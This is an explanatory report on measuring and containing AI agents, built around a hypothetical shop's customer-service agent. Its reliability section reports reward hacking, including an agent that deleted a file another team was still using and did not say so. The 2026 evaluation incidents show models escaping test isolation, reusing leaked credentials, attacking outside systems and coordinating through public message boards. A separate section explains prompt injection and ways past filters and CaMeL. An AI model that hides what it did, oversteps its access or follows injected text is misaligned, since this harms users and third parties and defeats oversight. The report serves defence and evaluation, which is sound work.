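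Most models were robust to faults and altered formats but sometimes struggled with rephrased requests. The result for faults deserves some caution because only about one call in 50 would have returned an error to the agent. The test program selected one call in five for a fault, but in the published pseudocode it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery.

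Recent models, especially Claude models, were better at estimating their overall success rate, but they were not reliably better at identifying which tasks they had failed, and on GAIA some of the newest were worse. All the models were badly overconfident on τ-bench, where most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures. A shop that sends only the agent's doubtful cases to an employee could therefore miss many failures.

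Safety improved most clearly. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is also the shop's main worry.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a narrow range of what agents do, and tried only one set of surrounding software on each. They relied on a language model to judge safety violations, and it can be wrong. Setting the randomness to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The study did not cover attacks.

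*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that financial firms use the same measures, keep the scores separate, and set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. A team that sets the minimums after seeing the results can always choose ones that its agent meets.

### Whether better models will be reliable anyway

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and complete confidence in its answers would be justified. But they point out that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tasks.

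*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each model eight times on every auditing task. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded on 29% of single attempts, but GLM-5.2 succeeded all eight times on 16% of the tasks and Kimi K3 on almost none. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the test, succeeded on 69% of single attempts and all eight times on 44% of the tasks.

Some evidence also supports the objection. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.2, which was among the 15 models in the Princeton tests, succeeded on 46% of single attempts and had an estimated 12% chance, averaged over the tasks, of getting the same task right 20 times in a row. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58% and 47%. Consistency rose much more than accuracy, which suggests that reliability can improve much faster than it did in the Princeton data. But on the auditing tasks, GPT-6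 Astra's success rate fell from 44% on single attempts to 13% on all eight, slightly worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Consistency on one kind of work seems to be poor evidence of consistency on another, so the shop has to run its own tasks repeatedly.

### How long a task an agent can be trusted with

Reliability can also be expressed as the length of task an agent can complete. The best-known series of such measurements is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs each model six times per task, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

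The 50% and 80% thresholds are too low to be much use to the shop, where 80% success would mean 200 failed tasks a day. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. METR expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar.

Horizons at different success rates can follow similar trends and still differ greatly in length. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long. If the same S-shaped curve (in the logarithm of task length) continued to hold at higher success rates, the model's 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of 16 hours, or under five minutes. This is an extrapolation of the kind METR avoids, but it shows that a long 50% horizon implies little about the length of tasks a model can complete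 reliably.

The measurements are also nearing their upper limit. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had already nearly saturated an expanded set of tasks.

### Successes that are not successes

All these figures depend on the scorer being able to recognise a success. Agents sometimes satisfy the scorer without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated in this way, averaged over 25 scenarios.

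The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The rates were highest for Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A scorer that checked only free space would have recorded a success. In the shop, an agent judged by the number of complaints it closes could raise its measured reliability by closing them without solving anything. Gray Swan's rates come from a chosen set of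 scenarios, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a particular agent will cheat at a particular shop.

### What testing can prove

Suppose an agent completes *n* test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

If a system completes *n* runs without failing, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Rabanser and colleagues gave each model 130 ordinary runs on τ-bench. Even if none had failed, those runs could only have shown a failure rate below 2.3%, or fewer than 23 failed tasks a day in the shop.

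To show that wrongful mass deletions happen less than once in 100,000 tasks, the shop would need 300,000 runs without one, which is 300 days of its normal traffic. Its actual agent would almost certainly fail this test, because at a true rate of one in 100,000, the shop should expect three deletions in 300,000 runs, and the chance of seeing none is 5%. Even an agent with a tenth of that rate would fail about one time in four. If the shop did see three deletions, it could conclude only that the true rate was probably between one in 34,000 and one in 480,000.

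The runs must also resemble the shop's real traffic, and repeating a few tasks is a poor substitute for testing many different ones. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance in Sonnet's scores. Because runs on the same task scored so similarly, five runs on each of 87 tasks give about as precise an estimate of the average score as 106 runs on different tasks. If only an unusual kind of request triggers a deletion, it may never appear in testing, however often the shop repeats its usual requests.

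Testing the safeguards takes far fewer runs. Catching all of 333 planted wrongful deletions would be enough to show that the safeguards miss no more than 0.9% of them, the most the shop can accept, provided the planted deletions resemble the real ones.

For the most dangerous systems, no practical amount of testing can show that failures are rare enough. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which is the lowest rate in the range for the strictest integrity level. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered running several separately written programs and letting them outvote a faulty one.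 To quantify the benefit, engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, and this is so rare that measuring it takes as much testing as before. Their argument applies to testing a program from the outside, so engineers can still use other evidence, such as a proof that the program cannot issue a certain command.

### Waymo: enough data for injuries, too little for deaths

Few autonomous systems have a record long enough for such statistics, but Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities do. According to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

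This is a lot of data for measuring injuries. Human drivers would have had hundreds of such crashes over that distance, so chance cannot explain a gap of 82%. The comparison itself could mislead, because Waymo has to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same streets, and people do not report every minor crash to the police. The company also kept changing its software over those miles, so the figure is an average over many versions, and the latest one has a much shorter record.

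Deaths are far rarer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's total is now about that large. At the average rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and one or two deaths would be unsurprising whether a fleet was as dangerous as human drivers or several times safer. Showing that a fleet's death rate was at most a fifth of the human average would take about 1.4 billion miles without a death.

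## Robustness: testing outside normal conditions and against attack

Waymo's injury record and the shop agent's failure rate hold only for the conditions in which they were measured. Robustness concerns what happens when conditions get worse. A part may break, a message may arrive garbled, the system may meet situations unlike those in its training, or someone may deliberately look for ways to make it fail.

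These problems need different tests. A tester can list the likely faults and cause each one, but nobody can list every unfamiliar situation, so the tester has to search for them and estimate how many are left. Knowing that a situation is normally rare is little help against an attacker, who will bring it about. The car industry has separate standards for these problems, as the introduction to ISO 21448 explains (ISO, 2022).

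| Problem | In the shop | Standard for cars | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults and odd inputs | The payment service times out, or half of a message is missing. | ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for odd inputs | Cause each one and check the result. |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A postal strike brings hundreds of complaints of a kind that used to be rare. | ISO 21448 | Search for new situations and estimate how often the remaining ones will occur. |
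| Attack | A customer hides an instruction in an email. | ISO/SAE 21434 | Let skilled people keep trying and count their attempts. |

### Faults and graceful degradation

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents with injected faults and rephrased requests, and an organization can do the same with its own tools. If each of the 20 calls in a typical task can time out, return an error or return nothing, testing each fault alone takes 60 runs, and testing every pair of faults in two different calls takes 1,710.

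The tester should check the shop's payments and database, because the agent's own report may be wrong. Suppose the payment service pays a $50 refund but times out before confirming it. The agent sees a failure, tries again and reports one successful refund, while the customer receives $100.

A system degrades gracefully if it gives up functions one at a time as conditions worsen and keeps the rest working safely. While the payment service is down, for example, the shop agent can still answer questions about orders and pass refund requests to an employee. For cars, ISO describes a fallback for cases such as a sensor blocked by ice, in which the driver or the system either keeps driving or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. At automation level 3 a person must be ready to perform the fallback, and from level 4 the system performs it alone.

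A fallback starts only when someone or something detects the problem. A dead sensor is easy to detect, but a system that has misread its situation may continue as normal. Attackers can also exploit fallbacks. If the shop agent passes every strange message to an employee, an attacker can send thousands of them and keep the employees from helping anyone else.

### When the mix of cases changes

A model's error rate depends on the cases it handles. Distribution shift occurs when the cases in use differ from those in training or testing. Suppose ten of the shop's 1,000 daily tasks are complaints about parcels lost abroad. The agent fails two of these and 18 of the other 990, for a total of 20 failures a day. A postal strike then raises lost-parcel complaints to 300 a day. At the same rates, the agent fails 60 of these and about 13 of the other 700 tasks, so its daily failures more than triple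 to about 73 even though the agent hasn't changed.

The shop could have predicted this if it had measured the failure rate for each type of request, but it has no rate for a type it has never seen. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that agents trained only on recorded data may behave unpredictably when conditions differ even slightly from those recorded. Testing on other data from the same period helps little, since that data probably has the same gaps. A harder test is to adjust the agent using requests from the spring and then try it on requests from December.

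### ISO 21448: known and unknown scenarios

A system can cause harm even when nothing in it has broken. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. In one ISO example, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The functional insufficiency is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. The weakness can also be in the specification, for instance if it omits an uncommon road sign.

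The standard classifies scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The table applies this to the shop.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A customer asks the agent to remove an old address. Testers repeat the case after each update. | Two customers share a name and an address, and the agent confuses them. Developers change the agent or stop giving it such cases. |
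| Unknown | Nobody has thought of the situation, and the agent would handle it safely. | Nobody has thought of the situation, and the agent would cause harm. Testers search for such cases. |

Testing moves scenarios from unknown to known, and changes to the system move them from hazardous to not hazardous. Testing can therefore lengthen the list of known hazards even though the system is no worse. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, also point out that the four areas represent numbers of scenarios, not amounts of risk, so one common scenario with severe consequences can matter more than a thousand rare ones.

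To find unknown scenarios, testers vary the details of known ones, either systematically or at random. For a car, they might vary speed, distance and light. For the shop agent, they might vary the language of a message or the number of orders in an account. Testers also need to combine details that tend to occur together. For example, road crews often close lanes at night, so a car meets closures in the dark more often than it would if the two were unrelated.

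Since no search is complete, the developer must also show that the remaining risk is low enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating that risk. The simplest evidence is a long test run that reveals no new hazards. If the shop tests its agent on 10,000 fresh requests and finds no new hazard, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than three requests in 10,000 would reveal one. At 1,000 tasks a day, a new hazard could still appear about every three days.

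The developer has to set up field monitoring before release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that this monitoring can include checking whether the estimate of remaining risk was accurate.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction in 2026 shows that a hazard can persist after its developer has found it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, gives the early history. On 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

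Waymo said that in the May incidents the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first is a failure of perception and the second a failure of decision, so better cameras alone might not have helped. The update that Waymo began installing on 16 June addressed both. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which is a form of graceful degradation. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

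The closed-lane incidents recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In the same week, another Waymo car tried to get around police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A department spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has an effective fix.

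By November the hazard was known, as ISO 21448 uses the term. But closed freeway lanes differ in their signs, cones, lighting and traffic, and the June update evidently did not make every such situation safe. An update can pass a replay of every past incident and still fail at a closure with a different layout.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven in May and three in November. Cars in a fleet share their software, so a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. This weakens any calculation that treats each car's errors as independent. The problem would not have shown up in Waymo's injury statistics. The company says none of the eleven incidents from October and November caused a collision or an injury.

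Waymo's interim remedy was to narrow the operating domain by stopping freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Earlier in the year, according to NHTSA, it had responded to a flooding problem by tightening the weather conditions in which its cars could drive. Such restrictions work quickly, but only if the system can tell where the boundary is. A map shows which roads are freeways but not which are flooded today, so Waymo had to use the weather as a rough guide.

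### Prompt injection

An attacker can deliberately create the conditions that make an agent fail. The main attack on agents is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a product review, so that the agent acts for the attacker.

The attack works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message in the same form. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, contrasts this with ordinary software, which keeps data and commands separate. A well-built database interface treats anything typed into a name field as a name, even if it is a command. A language model has no such barrier, so Mostafavi concludes that any untrusted text an agent retrieves amounts to executable code. That is somewhat too strong, because the model may not act on the text, but an agent that sometimes follows a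 stranger's instructions is still a serious problem.

Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in the AI office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw publicly and Microsoft fixed it.

### Why a low success rate misleads

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

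1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k rather than pass^k. An attacker could spread 500 attempts over a month, and they would make up less than 2% of the shop's traffic.

The formula holds only if attempts are independent and equally likely to work. An attacker who sends nearly the same message each time will succeed less often than the rate in the table, while one who learns from each failure will succeed more often. An average also doesn't show whether a successful attack will work again. If one message in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but an attacker who finds the right message can use it until someone notices. Testers should therefore rerun every attack that succeeds.

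To interpret a developer's published attack success rate, the shop needs to know how many attempts it is based on, whether the testers could adapt their attacks after each failure, and whether any filters were running. Keeping the risk of a successful attack over 500 attempts to about 5% requires a success rate of no more than about one in 10,000 per attempt. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row to show this with 95% confidence. Even then, the result would cover only attacks like those the tester tried.

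### Training the model and filtering its inputs

One defence is to train the model on examples of injected instructions until it usually ignores them. This protects every task and needs no change to the software around the model. But it only lowers *p*, and nobody can inspect the trained model to confirm that no injected instruction will work.

Another defence is a filter that blocks incoming text that looks like an attack. If a filter stopped nine in ten of the injections that would otherwise succeed, a success rate of 1% per attempt would fall to 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds would fall from 99% to 39%. This assumes that the attacker keeps sending the same range of messages. A real attacker can reword the blocked ones, and Mostafavi warns that small changes in wording often get malicious text past filters.

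Prompt-based defences and extra training both make attacks harder, which helps against a casual attacker. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that neither provides a formal guarantee, and that both remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to limit what an injection can do even if it succeeds against the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces CaMeL's basic structure to a 2023 proposal by Willison, in which one model plans and acts while another reads the untrusted material.

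Suppose a customer who has signed in to the shop's website emails the shop about a broken kettle, and the email contains a hidden instruction to pay the refund into someone else's account. A CaMeL-style shop agent would handle the email as follows.

1. The planning model receives only the shop's own instructions for dealing with customer messages. Without seeing the email, it writes a short program that will find out what the customer wants, look up the order, pay any refund due and send a confirmation.
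2. The program asks a second, quarantined model to read the email and return the type of request and the order number. Suppose the hidden instruction takes over this model completely. The model has no tools, so it can only return false answers.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags both answers as coming from the email. A tag records where a value came from and who may read it, and it stays with the value through later steps.
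4. The program uses the customer's login to look up her orders and payment card in the shop's database. The interpreter tags these values as coming from the database.
5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the call against the shop's policy. The order must belong to the signed-in customer, and the refund must go to her card from the database. If the planning model had carelessly written a program that took the account number from the email, the tag would reveal this and the interpreter would refuse to pay.

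The separation in the first two steps stops the email from adding actions to the plan, but the email could still supply a false account number for a payment already in the plan. CaMeL adds the tags to address this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an address taken from an email stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that includes prompt injections, while completing about as many tasks as before. The design also lets the shop run a stricter test than counting successful attacks, by replacing the quarantined model with a program that always returns whatever would help an attacker most. If the interpreter still refuses every forbidden payment, it doesn't matter whether a real attacker would need one attempt or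 500 to take over that model.

### What an attacker can still do

The interpreter checks where a value came from, but it cannot check whether the value is true. A customer can still claim that a working kettle arrived broken and receive a refund on her own card. The shop would need the same checks against this fraud if an employee read the email instead of the AI system.

An email can also influence which part of the plan runs. The shop's program handles refunds, changes of address and requests to close an account differently, and the email determines which one applies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering and acknowledges that Multi-CaMeL, its extension of the design to several agents, permits it. An injected instruction could make the program treat a question about delivery as a request to close the account. The shop can limit the damage by leaving irreversible actions out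 of plans that do not need them.

The tags can be wrong too. Suppose the program sets a value called "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions none, the interpreter does not update the value and leaves it marked as trusted, although it depends on the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* confirms that Multi-CaMeL inherits this gap from CaMeL's interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves that, in its formal model, changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value treated as trusted. The proof does not cover an interpreter that fails to track some of these dependencies.

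*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three further weaknesses. CaMeL treats the first instruction it receives as trusted, so a shop that gave the customer's email to the planning model would lose the protection entirely. An attacker may manipulate the system's output text, for example by making a reply to the customer state a false returns policy. Information can also leak through indirect signs, such as how long a task takes. Training and filtering remain useful alongside CaMeL, because a quarantined model that resists injection is less likely to choose the wrong branch or put a false statement into a reply.

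## Containment: limiting what the system can reach

CaMeL is designed on the assumption that an attacker may take over a model, and containment extends that assumption to the whole agent. The shop doesn't need to know whether a bad command will come from an attacker, a garbled message or a mistake if the same limit stops all of them. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an "untrusted service account", a login for a program that is not assumed to be safe.

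An engineer usually limits the agent's credentials first, then its files, network connections, spending and rate of action, and finally its interactions with other agents. Each limit has to be enforced outside the model, where the agent cannot change it. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which covers testing rather than ordinary use, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

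### Credentials and least privilege

A credential, such as a password or an access token, proves to another system that the agent may do something. Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its current task requires. Over a week, the shop agent has to read orders, edit addresses, close customer accounts and issue refunds. If it has one permanent account, that account needs all of these permissions, for every customer, all the time, even though any single task requires far less access.

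The shop can therefore issue a new token for each task. When a customer signs in and asks for help, the login system creates a token that covers only her records and expires after 15 minutes. If she asks about a delivery date, the token lets the agent only read her records. If she wants to change her address, it also lets the agent edit her addresses. The database checks the token on every command, so a command to delete the records of everyone in a town fails. At worst, the agent can damage one customer's records per task.

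The customer number must again come from her login, not from the agent, because a wrong number from the agent would produce a valid token for the wrong person.

The most common misconfiguration is a shared administrator account, which takes less work to set up than separate tokens. Agents have deleted companies' live databases using credentials that gave them more access than their tasks required. Permissions also pile up when someone grants one for a single job and forgets to withdraw it.

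An agent can also use credentials that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which one of its models reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and a second test in which a model found credentials for a real website and used them. A token that expires within minutes is much less dangerous if exposed. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

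### Files: containers, virtual machines and separate computers

Limits on file access keep the agent away from stored passwords and other customers' data. They also stop it from altering its own logs or the programs that restrict it. Engineers enforce these limits by running the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that holds only the files it needs. Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the systems around them.

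| Sandbox | What it shares with other systems | What could let the agent out |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel, the core of the operating system, which gives each container its own view of files and programs | A flaw in the kernel, or a careless setting |
| Virtual machine | The physical computer, which a program called a hypervisor divides into simulated computers, each with its own operating system | A flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device, usually a smaller target than a whole kernel |
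| Separate physical computer | Only the cables, accounts and removable media that connect it to anything else | One of those connections |

A container is probably enough for the shop agent, which calls a fixed set of tools. An agent that writes and runs its own programs has many more chances to hit a flaw in the kernel, so a virtual machine suits it better. Separate hardware makes the most sense for testing how well a model can break into computers.

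A common mistake is to make file exchange easier by giving the sandbox access to a folder on the main computer that also holds passwords or startup scripts. The choice of sandbox then makes no difference.

File isolation and network isolation each fail without the other. If the shop restricts only files, the agent can still send out any customer record it is allowed to read, or connect to another computer whose files are unrestricted. If the shop restricts only the network, the agent can change a script that a program with full network access will run later.

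### Network connections

The safest starting point is to block every connection and then permit only those the task requires, which Pan and colleagues call default-deny access with allowlisted targets. The shop agent needs its database, the payment service and the email service. A firewall outside the sandbox can block everything else, including an attempt to send the customer list to an unknown address.

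Engineers often leave the network open because an agent may need to download software. Keirstead, an outside expert interviewed by the technology news site The Stack, proposed that the agent instead ask an external operator to put the software in a read-only location. He also said that standard practice in high-security tests is to put the sandbox behind a hardware data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. A customer-service agent could hardly work behind a diode, because it has to both receive and send messages.

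A narrow list can still allow too much. If it includes a public website where anyone can post, the agent can use that site to reach people and programs that are not on the list. The shop has the same problem with the email service, so it has to restrict recipients as well as the connection.

### The 2026 tests that affected outside systems

In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported that models being tested for hacking ability had acted on real systems outside the test. Evaluators often switch off some of a model's safeguards in such tests to measure its full ability, so the tests depend heavily on containment.

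The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own. Hugging Face reported an attack on 11 July, and ten days later OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out during an evaluation. OpenAI had isolated the test environment from the internet, but the models exploited security flaws to get out. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were doing this.

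In tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers, models could reach the internet without breaking out because the test environment had been connected to it by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had invented a company for the models to attack, whose name matched a real domain. A few models attacked the real site. OpenAI's models had been told that they had no internet access, so they had good reason to think the site was part of the exercise.

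Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. This happened in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Irregular reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Watching a few runs would almost certainly not have revealed the fault, but trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox would have revealed it at once. A low rate also gives little protection at this scale, since at one in 10,000, a series of 5,000 simulations has a 39% chance of at least one such incident.

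The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. The agents worked inside virtual machines, but AISI deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting harm.

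No agent tried to break out of AISI's virtual machines. The file boundary held, and all 19 actions went through the network. AISI had accepted open network access with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. The task was also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible to solve within the rules. These conditions may explain why AISI's rate was so much higher than Irregular's, and they make both rates poor predictors of the results of a different test.

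| Test | Open boundary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | The network: the isolation had flaws that the models could exploit. | OpenAI announced work on security, monitoring and alignment. |
| Irregular's tests for several developers | The network: Irregular's environment had internet access by mistake. | Irregular disabled the evaluation, added safeguards and called for a fresh check of invented names before each run. |
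| AISI's July test | The network: AISI allowed internet access without limiting its use. | AISI tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. |

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute made its three changes before resuming most evaluations around the start of October. Anthropic has since added several independent controls, including a technical check that each sandbox is isolated, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a blog post by the compliance firm Captain Compliance.

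Better training may make such actions rarer. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, and both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. But models in Irregular's tests mistook a real website for a simulated one, so an evaluator still needs a boundary that works when the model makes that mistake.

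### Spending and rate of action

Some harmful actions use only permissions the agent must have. The shop cannot remove the right to pay refunds, but it can limit how much the agent pays. The largest possible loss is then

loss = cap per day × days until someone notices.

The shop agent normally refunds about $1,000 a day. If bad refunds go undetected for three days, a cap of $2,000 a day limits the loss to $6,000, whatever the agent does. Without a cap, an agent that used all of its 20,000 daily tool calls to pay $50 refunds would cost the shop $1 million a day.

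A cap also has to leave room for ordinary variation. If every refund were $50 and customers asked for them independently, at an average of 20 a day, the shop would exceed 40 in a day only about once a century. Real requests are less regular, and a faulty batch of kettles could bring 60 valid claims in a morning. An employee would then have to raise the cap, which the agent must not be able to do itself.

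The payment service should track the total paid and refuse payments above the cap. If the agent's own software tracks it, a restart may reset the total to zero. Some budget tools only send a warning, which doesn't help if nobody reads it over the weekend. The cap should cover all copies of the agent together, since ten copies with separate $2,000 caps can pay out $20,000 a day. It should also apply to any 24-hour period, because a cap per calendar day lets the agent pay $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after.

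A spending cap doesn't limit false emails or lost records, so the shop also needs hourly limits on messages and deletions. These limits give employees more time to notice a problem before it affects every customer.

### Other agents

An agent that lacks permission for an action may be able to get another agent to do it. Suppose the shop also runs a stock agent that can edit the whole database. If the stock agent carries out any request from another agent, the customer-service agent can mistakenly request a deletion that its own narrow token doesn't permit, and the stock agent will make it.

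The remedy is to send the original permission along with the request. The database then checks whether the customer's task allowed the deletion, whichever agent issues the command. Pan and colleagues recommend this for every consequential action, because an agent can blur permissions when it summarises them for the next agent. They cite experiments in which violations of authority increased with the number of handoffs in some hierarchies of agents, even as the agents completed more tasks.

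Shared memory can have the same effect more slowly. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store information from permission to let it influence later actions. A customer's remark that "refunds over $100 need no check" may be harmless in a conversation record, but if an agent later copies it into a list of working rules, every agent that reads the list may follow it.

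Agents can also communicate through places nobody set up for the purpose. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a message board that emerged before the attack and reappeared after it was wiped. Separating agents therefore requires closing off any outside site or storage they can all write to, as well as the direct links between them.

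### Whether containment can be complete

Lampson's 1973 paper on confinement already had a rule for such handoffs. If a confined program calls another program that nobody trusts, the second program must be confined too. The simplest way to confine a program is to isolate it totally, but this seldom leaves it useful. Lampson therefore looked at how a program with some outside contact might leak a customer's data. It could write the data to a file, send it in a message, or encode it in the bill for its services, which has to reach the program's owner. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, in a pattern that another program could observe, which Lampson called a covert channel. He argued that the customer, not the program, must determine what passes through both the bill and the covert channels, for instance by having a fixed price so that the bill reveals nothing about the data.

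Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, argue that perfect containment of a superintelligent program is impossible in principle. They define containment as an algorithm that prevents a program from harming people but lets it run when it is harmless. Such an algorithm must determine whether a program would cause harm, and they prove that no general method for doing so exists.

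1. Suppose a checker can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with an input *y*. Write a new program that first simulates *T* on *y*, harmlessly, and does something harmful if *T* ever finishes.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when *T* finishes. By examining it, the checker would therefore reveal whether *T* finishes on *y*.
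4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every *T* and *y*. The checker therefore cannot exist.

The proof depends little on superintelligence and applies equally to short scripts that any programmer might write. Superintelligence enters the argument because a superintelligent system could presumably run any program. Strictly, the proof also assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, but checking every state one could reach would take far too long to be useful.

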